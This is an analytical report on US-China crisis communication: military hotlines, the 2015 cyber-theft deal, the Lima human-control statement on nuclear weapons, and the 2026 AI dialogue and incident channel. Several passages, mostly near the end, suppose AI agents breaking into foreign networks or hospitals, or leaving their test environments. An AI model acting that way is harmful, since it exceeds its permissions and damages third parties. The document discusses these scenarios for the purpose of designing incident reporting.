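An American commander made the first operational call on the hotline in May 2008, successfully arranging with a Chinese general two flights of relief supplies after the Sichuan earthquake. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that when Americans called, "It just rang." The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said at the time that he had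 not used the hotline, so someone else probably made the call Gunness remembers, or made it on another line.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he says, they promised to check with their leaders, but nothing happened. This suggests that the equipment worked but the staff did not have permission to discuss sensitive subjects.

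China's best-known refusal of a call came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined (CNN, 2023). Its defence ministry said that shooting down what it called a civilian balloon had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a call (The Washington Times, 2023).

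This was an imperfect test of a crisis line, because the balloon was already in the sea and a call could not have saved anyone. Washington had also used a conversation as a signal that week, by calling off its secretary of state's visit to Beijing. But the Chinese explanation is worrying. A crisis line that requires a good atmosphere will seldom work, because the atmosphere is rarely good just after one military has destroyed something belonging to the other.

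Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, thinks the two governments understand hotlines in basically different ways. China's leaders decide slowly and together, which leaves little room for a general to speak for himself. They also suspect that Washington wants a hotline so it can provoke China and then talk its way out of the consequences. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, argued in 2011 that Western armed forces think transparency produces trust, whereas China's think trust has to come first. On the Chinese view, it makes little sense to offer a rival a hotline because you distrust him.

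### Suspended talks

China retaliated for US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 by cancelling three kinds of military talks, including the maritime meetings, and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change and drug control. In November 2023 Xi and Biden agreed to restore high-level military communication. The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024, its first meeting since December 2021, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*.

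Nuclear talks also stopped over Taiwan. American and Chinese officials held a rare round on arms control in Washington in November 2023. Sun Xiaobo, who now coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese side. In July 2024 the ministry said it was postponing the next round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks were meant to reduce the danger of nuclear war, which China presumably also wants, but Beijing was still willing to give them up in protest.

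Low-level technical talks may survive disputes better than high-level ones. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime meeting went ahead. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, a Vietnamese analysis, attributes this to the agreement's flexible, non-binding form. That can't be the whole explanation, since the form was the same in 2022, when China cancelled the meetings. The smaller provocation in 2024 probably mattered more. CGTN reported that the working group met again in Hawaii in May 2026, so the agreement has lasted 28 years, although it achieved little in its first crisis.

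### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber theft

During the same period, the two governments reached one agreement that limited their actions, and outsiders could partly measure its results. For years, American companies had accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs and business plans to benefit Chinese competitors. Obama and Xi had set up a cybersecurity working group in 2013, but China withdrew in May 2014 after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking.

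Shortly before Xi's state visit in September 2015, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. At the White House on 25 September, the two presidents announced what Obama called a "common understanding". He also threatened sanctions against Chinese hackers who continued (Spetalnick and Martina, 2015).

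The China-US agreement on commercial cyber-theft was not set out in a joint signed document. Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* quotes a White House fact sheet, whose main commitment is that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. According to the same extract, both governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to report back on their investigations. A ministerial dialogue would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, and the two sides agreed to set up a hotline for requests that stalled.

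The main promise is narrowly worded. It covers only governments, not hackers who work for themselves, and the word "knowingly" lets a government plead ignorance. It also applies only to theft for commercial advantage, which leaves out ordinary espionage. Chinese hackers were widely suspected of having just stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people from the US government, and the agreement did not prohibit doing it again. The distinction between commercial and ordinary espionage came from the United States, which spies on foreign governments and did not want to stop, but denies stealing secrets for its companies. Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations* points out that China had never before accepted that this kind of commercial theft was wrong.

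The early evidence was mixed. In October 2015 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American companies since the agreement, starting the day after it was announced. But in June 2016 FireEye, another American security company, reported on 262 break-ins since 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese interests, and found that the monthly number had fallen by about 90% in two years.

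It is hard to know how much of this fall to credit to the agreement, because the fall began around mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing fits much better with the American charges of May 2014 and the public exposure of Chinese hacking units that had begun in 2013. FireEye also pointed to changes inside China, where Xi was reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corrupt officers, some of whom may have been hacking for private customers on the side. However, the steepest part of the fall came in the summer of 2015, when Washington was openly considering sanctions and both governments were preparing for Xi's visit. This suggests that the threat of sanctions and the negotiations had some effect, even if the agreement's wording did not.

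The hackers may also have become better at hiding. A security company can count only the break-ins that it or its customers discover. The best evidence for this explanation came in December 2018, when the United States charged two men with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. According to the indictment, their group had since about 2014 been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. One such break-in can give hackers access to dozens of customers. The campaign therefore continued throughout the period when FireEye's count was falling, but would have added very little to it.

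The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the promise in October 2017. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the promise allowed. China denied this. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had less left to threaten China with.

The agreement probably reduced commercial theft, mostly by military hackers, for a year or two, probably because China wanted to avoid sanctions at a delicate moment. It lost its effect as other hackers took over the work and relations got worse.

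### From Woodside to Geneva

The AI talks began with Biden and Xi's meeting at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The two leaders noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI and agreed that officials would discuss them. They did not promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons or the control of nuclear warheads, although the South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that they would.

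Those officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two delegations are listed in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024):

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
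| Other participants | Officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce | The foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the CAC and the party's foreign affairs office |

(Yang's role comes from China's readout, which Geopolitechs translated.)

The American delegation's leaders specialised in technology, while the Chinese delegation's leader was responsible for relations with the United States. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the delegates could discuss military AI but could not speak for the people who buy or command it. China sent the CAC, which would have to enforce anything the two sides agreed about Chinese companies, but the United States had no equivalent agency to send.

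The agenda was how each side saw the risks of AI and tried to manage them. American officials had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese side raised them anyway. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that both governments said in their readouts that they had exchanged views on risk, and both used the word "constructive". In its readout, the US also mentioned concerns about "misuse of AI", including by China, while China objected in its own to American "restrictions and pressure". Neither readout recorded any agreement, even on a date for the next meeting.

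Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* blamed Washington's "obsession" with competition for hindering cooperation. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, warned that AI talks could not be fully isolated from the rest of the relationship and that other disputes could derail them.

There was no second round under Biden, although a Chinese readout of high-level talks in Beijing that August mentioned plans for one. Neither government gave a public reason. The chip restrictions are an obvious possible reason, because China wanted to discuss them, the United States did not, and the Biden administration tightened them again in December 2024. Time was also short. Americans elected a new president less than six months after the Geneva talks, and Chinese officials had little reason to bargain with an administration that was about to leave.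 A disagreement about who should attend may also have added to the delay, since technical talks need technical experts on both sides. All of these factors may have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

Biden met Xi for the last time as president in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries.

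If both countries keep to the sentence, no American or Chinese computer will order a nuclear attack by itself. But it is a political statement that doesn't define human control, and neither country can check whether the other is complying. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI system could launch a conventional missile at a Chinese early-warning radar without breaking it, even though such a strike could start a nuclear war.

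The Biden administration made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear strategy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

| Step | What AI might do | Lima statement | US policy of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classify a flash that a satellite has seen as a missile | Does not mention it | Human involved, if the step is critical |
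| Assessment | Combine satellite and radar data into a probability of attack | Does not mention it | Human involved, if the step is critical |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Does not mention it | Human involved, if the step is critical |
| Decision | Order an attack | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Launch | Pass on the order or aim the missile | Unclear | Human involved, if the step is critical |

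Suppose software reports that an attack is 97% certain and recommends a single response, and a president has eight minutes to choose. No human has looked at the raw data. If the president approves the recommendation, the decision complies with the Lima statement because a human made it, but in practice the software's estimate may have determined the decision.

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War happened at the assessment stage. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would probably involve far more missiles. Because Petrov had no power to launch anything, a government could replace an officer in his role with software and still comply with the wording agreed in Lima.

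Warning systems are becoming more important in China. China had about 500 warheads, against 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to the estimate RSIS cites. It traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but the Pentagon believes it is now preparing its forces to launch as soon as they detect incoming missiles. This would leave commanders only minutes to judge a warning and would tempt them to let software help.

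The two governments had good reasons to start with the narrow promise. Warning systems are secret, and almost all modern ones contain some automation, so a rule about them would need definitions that neither side wants to discuss with the other. The promise about the final decision probably required no concession from either government, since leaders rarely want to hand over their most important power. Still, it gave officials a sentence that both presidents had accepted and that later talks could extend.

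The second sentence on military AI was much weaker. The leaders stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's delegation used nearly the same words at the A Coruña summit in February 2026.

### Unofficial dialogues

The Sanya Initiative, which brought retired American and Chinese officers together for unofficial meetings, began in February 2008. Such meetings risk becoming a channel for lobbying. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese participants asked the Americans for help with laws that Beijing disliked, including the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States provides arms to Taiwan. Retired admiral Bill Owens, who led the American side, later published an article against that law. Observers noted that he had business interests in China. The two sides were also unequal, because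 retired Chinese generals are only nominally independent of the state.

The main Track 2 dialogue on military AI began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's security research centre. It was led by John Allen, a retired general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The participants discussed which targets should be off limits for AI weapons and how much oversight humans should have. They also worked on a glossary, which is useful because China's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes most of what Americans mean by the term.

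The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American and Chinese governments. Official delegations from the two governments met there in May 2024. A separate group of senior scientists, concerned mainly with civilian AI, drew up red lines in Beijing in March 2024.

No official on either side has publicly traced the Lima statement to these meetings, but a link is plausible. Fu Ying has access to China's leaders, the Brookings-Tsinghua group had spent five years on human oversight of weapons, and Henry Kissinger had discussed AI with Xi in Beijing in July 2023. The statement also has a simpler official origin. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul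 Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. The unofficial talks may have helped Chinese officials understand the request and see that they would give up little by agreeing, though official readouts would be unlikely to show that kind of influence.

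## The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026 and what they agreed on AI

The two governments resumed official AI talks in 2026, two years after the single round in Geneva. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Both governments put their September agreement on further talks and an incident channel in writing. In November an American official also reported an understanding on military decisions. This would be the more important result, but his statement is so far the only evidence for it.

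### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump's state visit lasted from 13 to 15 May and was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University. The two leaders discussed AI, but neither government emphasized it. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no explicit mention of technology issues in either side's readout. The White House's summary, *Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with a plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn.

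Beijing gave the clearest confirmation a few days later. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Guo described the subject broadly as the governance of AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had in mind a narrower protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

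Bessent's idea suits both governments, since neither wants a terrorist group to have a model that can help design a pathogen. But China would have to change more to carry it out. An American company that keeps its best model on its own servers can guard the files and monitor who uses the model. Many Chinese companies publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download, including criminal gangs. A serious protocol would therefore have to restrict the open releases that Xi encouraged in his July speech. The AI results that the two governments announced in September included no such protocol.

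Specialists differed on the value of the May agreement. Fudan's analysis credited the visit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US-China dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Caution was reasonable because an earlier promise to talk, made at Woodside in 2023, had led to only one meeting.

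### The September talks between Bessent and He Lifeng

By July, the two sides expected to discuss frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection at the Washington summit, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. The dates do not fit this claim very well, because Trump had agreed to a dialogue in May, two months before China formed those partnerships.

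Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, held the preparatory talks in the United States the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. The two sides had already discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Bessent had argued then for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

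The Chinese account of the weekend was friendly but had almost no substance. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Chinese officials use these adjectives for most meetings that don't break down, and the commerce ministry used them again in November for talks about farm products.

On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism.

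The mechanism is a significant change because Bessent and He are far more senior than the officials who led the delegations in Geneva. They also meet regularly, which participants in earlier AI talks did not, and the September round was the eighth in their series. Disputes over Taiwan may also be less likely to disrupt trade talks than military talks, which China has repeatedly suspended.

Handling AI alongside trade also has drawbacks. The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce, so AI had to compete for time. A fight over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands a military or regulates AI companies. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into an American power company's network, Bessent could ask for help from He Lifeng, who would have to call the CAC. In the reverse case, Bessent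 would have no equivalent agency to call.

### Washington: the SI Dialogue and the incident channel

Xi's state visit to the United States lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its list of results late on Friday the 25th, and China published its own the next day. The table compares the American list, as Berkowitz reports it, with a short Xinhua news item, *Urgent* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry's wording, which AFP quotes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

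| | American account | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" or SI, which both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence or AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
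| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name, the accounts match almost phrase for phrase, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. This makes the September agreement the best documented of the year. The difference between "by" and "in" November may only reflect Berkowitz's paraphrase. Xinhua calls the November meeting "the next round", so China evidently counts the weekend talks between Bessent and He as the first.

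The agreement also commits the two governments to little. They promised only to exchange views and create a channel. They did not define an incident or set any limit on what AI systems may do. Xi had called for human control during the visit, but the phrase appears in neither list of AI results.

Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails at the time because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a copy of a Straits Times report. China was more positive about the result and described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as Anadolu reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

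### The dispute over the name

The White House told reporters that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked his term. Reuters reported that China valued Washington's use of the term, but this does not commit Beijing to using it. Chinese officials have continued to write "artificial intelligence", including in their readout of the November meeting.

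This matters because "superintelligence" already has another meaning. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, which nobody claims to have built. A late November article from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, confusingly uses "SI" throughout for ordinary AI. The same article describes an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people in every field, and quotes a congresswoman who wants to ban artificial superintelligence, presumably in the researchers' sense.

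Diplomats can use two names for the same talks, as they do for disputed islands, but the difference could cause disagreements over later texts. If the two governments agreed that no SI system may operate without human supervision, an American lawyer using the administration's definition would apply the rule to a program that sorts satellite photographs, while a Chinese lawyer using the term's older sense could argue that the rule did not yet apply to anything. The Chinese wording is safer here because "AI incident" at least refers to systems that exist.

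### Preparing for November

Chinese and American accounts of what should come next only partly overlapped. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with links to Chinese state media, often hints at official thinking. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November.

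玉渊谭天 made three suggestions. The first was to agree on how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. The second was to set rules for reporting incidents, with consequences for a side that fails to report. The third was to place the talks within a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries are heard. These suggestions are not an agreed agenda, but the first two would fill the largest gaps in the September text. The first also resembles China's safety framework, which already grades risks, so Chinese negotiators would already have a draft to work from.

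In the same article, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that his state could go first and build trust. Many of the leading American AI laboratories are in California, so its rules matter to them. But a state cannot make a treaty with China or speak for the Pentagon.

Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that neither country should have illusions about their differences on AI, and that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Each side would use the direct channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying the work had begun "at President Trump's direction".

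He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. Neither subject is in the September texts. Testing before release is the more practical of the two, because both countries have something to offer. Chinese developers already file their public models with a regulator, and American laboratories have published tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri similarly proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system.

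Still, Bessent was speaking only for the United States, and his "expect to exchange" expressed a hope about future talks. Exchanging best practices would not oblige either government to adopt them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump felt able to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

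### Shenzhen: three American statements and one Chinese sentence

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected.

The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout attributes this recommendation to Xi alone. Trump's reported remarks concern the relationship in general and Taiwan. The only new agreement in the text is to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the text does not indicate whether the plan will cover AI.

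The American side said more about AI but was less consistent. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in his APEC speech. The next day, at the White House, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a National Public Radio report, calls this a new move for him and notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them.

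The two remarks are consistent if Trump objects to multilateral rules but accepts a deal he makes himself. He may also have changed his mind because of events at home. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. In September he had still been reluctant to add any guardrails.

Bessent, who had been due to travel to China for the meeting, gave a third version on CNBC, also on 20 November. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report. Trump described guardrails as something the two countries were going to do, whereas Bessent described something they had already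 agreed, though they may have meant the same conversation.

### Whether China has confirmed the military understanding

VOA found that the understanding "was not included in any written statement released after the talks". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, compared Bessent's words with the Chinese foreign ministry's account and found that the ministry made a general call for human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. China had therefore not confirmed the understanding in its published accounts of the meeting.

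The understanding's absence from the Chinese readout is weaker evidence against Bessent than it looks, because the readout also omits the AI dialogue and the incident channel, and China certainly agreed to both. The understanding also fits what China had been saying all year. In March its defence ministry objected to giving algorithms power over life and death, and Xi would have had no obvious reason to refuse Trump a similar statement.

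The comparison with Lima gives less support to Bessent's account. In 2024 both governments included the promise about nuclear weapons in their own summaries, which shows that China will publish a commitment of this kind when it has accepted the wording. After Shenzhen it published only its usual position. The trip had also produced few concrete results, which gave Bessent a reason to play up the conversation, and military policy is not part of a Treasury secretary's job.

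Most likely, Xi repeated his general principle, or agreed when Trump applied it to weapons, and nobody negotiated a text. In that case, Bessent reported a real exchange but made it sound more settled than it was. Centrum.cz leaves open whether the presidents agreed on specific rules or only shared an attitude. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

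### How far the understanding would reach

Bessent described the understanding in two very different ways in the same interview. The broad version is that humans must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, while the narrow one is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table shows how both versions and the Lima statement would apply to five cases.

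| Case | Lima statement, 2024 | Bessent's narrow version | Bessent's broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders a nuclear attack. | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Software launches conventional missiles at an early-warning radar. | Not covered | Ruled out, if the strike is "major" | Ruled out |
| A drone sinks one patrol boat without anyone's approval. | Not covered | Probably not covered | Ruled out |
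| A general approves a three-day air campaign, and software then picks every target. | Not covered | Allowed, because a human was involved in the launch | Ruled out, unless someone is involved in each choice |
| A warship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile. | Not covered | Probably not covered | Ruled out |

The last case makes it hard to take the broad version literally. Both navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may react too slowly, and neither is likely to remove them. The narrow version is probably closer to what the two leaders would endorse.

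Even the narrow version would go well beyond the Lima agreement. It would cover the strike on an early-warning radar if both sides agreed that this is a major operation, as each surely would if its own radar were hit. Its weak point is the word "launched", because most of the killing in an air campaign comes after the launch, and a commander could approve the whole campaign at the start and leave the rest to the software. Centrum.cz also asks whether one approval for the operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike.

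"Involved" is also weaker than "human control" in the Lima statement. Someone who watches a screen and could object is involved in a decision, but may not control it. Reuters mentions "other safeguards" as part of the agreement, which Bessent did not explain.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He supports the principle, but worries that commanders will rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. Any military that adopts AI for speed, including the American one, always has a reason to interpret "involved" as loosely as it can.

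Liao also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants people to do this "homework" before a disaster. Developing these scenarios would be a sensible task for the SI Dialogue. Officials could take a case like the patrol boat, compare what each side's rules would require, and see where they disagree. Neither government would have to reveal how its weapons work, and both would learn more than they would from another statement about human control.

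Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin during the trip, the first time all three had met together. KJZZ reports that they agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Those discussions would be a natural place to ask Russia to make the same promise that China and the United States made in Lima, though KJZZ does not mention AI as a subject.

### Whether the November round took place

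The September agreement required the dialogue to meet again in November. The Shenzhen summit could arguably count, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue, but the two presidents met for an hour and also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan, which is not the kind of meeting the agreement describes. The caption above Abiri's 24 November article in Caixin still listed the next dialogue as set for that month.

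Only one report, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gives a date. It says the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism, and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. The newspaper names He and Bessent as the chairs of the September round but does not say who would attend the November meeting or where it would be held. It also says the talks had become routine, which was premature after one round.

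It is unclear whether officials met on that day. Both governments said little after Geneva, so a meeting could have taken place without a prominent announcement. If there was no meeting, they missed the only deadline in the September agreement.

Even on farm trade, an easier subject than AI, the two countries took six months to get from the leaders' promise to a working meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in May to create a Board of Trade, which formally began operating in late September. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Straits Times that farm trade is relatively straightforward compared with AI and chip controls. He expects the two countries to start with such subjects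 because they can produce results and build trust.

There is no public evidence yet that the incident channel works. Officials have described it only as something they have agreed to establish or are establishing. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Either government could have quietly set up a telephone line, but without a known alert threshold and a responsible official, it would be little better than calling the embassy.

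### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In May the two governments promised to support each other in hosting the 2026 APEC and G20 meetings, so both have reason to want the Miami summit to go smoothly. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the summit.

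In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says that the presidents have reached enough understandings and that their working teams should now carry them out. He was talking about the relationship as a whole. On AI, the easiest step would be for both governments to publish one sentence stating what Bessent described. Neither side would have to give up any weapons, and the sentence would show whether Xi had agreed to the narrow version, the broad one or neither.

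Trade may interfere with the AI talks. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after the summit, and He and Bessent are also responsible for the trade negotiations.

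## How an incident channel between the two governments would work

Neither government has published a design for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September. In early October, Bessent was still proposing a notification process on the assumption that Beijing would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. So most of the public detail comes from outside specialists.

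Any design needs roughly the same chain of people, and a warning goes no further if one of them fails to act. Someone at a company notices that an AI system has done something dangerous and reports it to the company's own government. Officials there judge whether it is serious enough to pass on. If it is, they notify the other government, answer its questions and protect any information it shares in return.

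### From the company to the other capital

Every later step in an incident channel would depend on detection, because a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. In its May 2026 guidelines, China asks developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents.

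Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California already does this to some extent. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law mainly covers incidents that hurt people or raise the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI writes that it investigates an incident and then determines whether it has to report it, so the company is the first to judge its own case. The state office may pass reports on to the federal government but doesn't have to. A working channel would need a federal rule requiring that the reports reach the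 officials who run it.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents require faster reporting. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident on their networks, and most other operators have had four. But these deadlines are for organisations whose own networks suffer harm, such as a Chinese hospital that an agent has broken into. They are much less suited to a Chinese laboratory whose agent has broken into a hospital abroad.

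In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Karson and Koh describe domestic incident reporting as underdeveloped in both countries. They see some progress in China, whose 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They still recommend starting on the channel now, because domestic systems may take too long to mature.

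Proposed thresholds for notifying the other government vary widely. Bessent's mechanism would cover incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Karson and Koh would count only incidents that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response.

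An agent that copied a few files from a foreign ministry's server and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's or Karson and Koh's. A low threshold could swamp officials with minor notices, while a high one would exclude near misses that both sides could learn from. Two thresholds would probably be best. Technical staff could tell each other about any confirmed cross-border break-in, and political officials would hear only about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, favors involving the two leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure.

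Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end, as it does for nuclear risk notices, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has agreements to test models from the main American laboratories before release. In China they would pair the foreign ministry with the CAC. Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff, since a diplomat who reads that an agent has left its test environment may not know whether the report is urgent. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, agencies in both countries have partial responsibility for frontier AI, and neither government has a settled way of combining their work.

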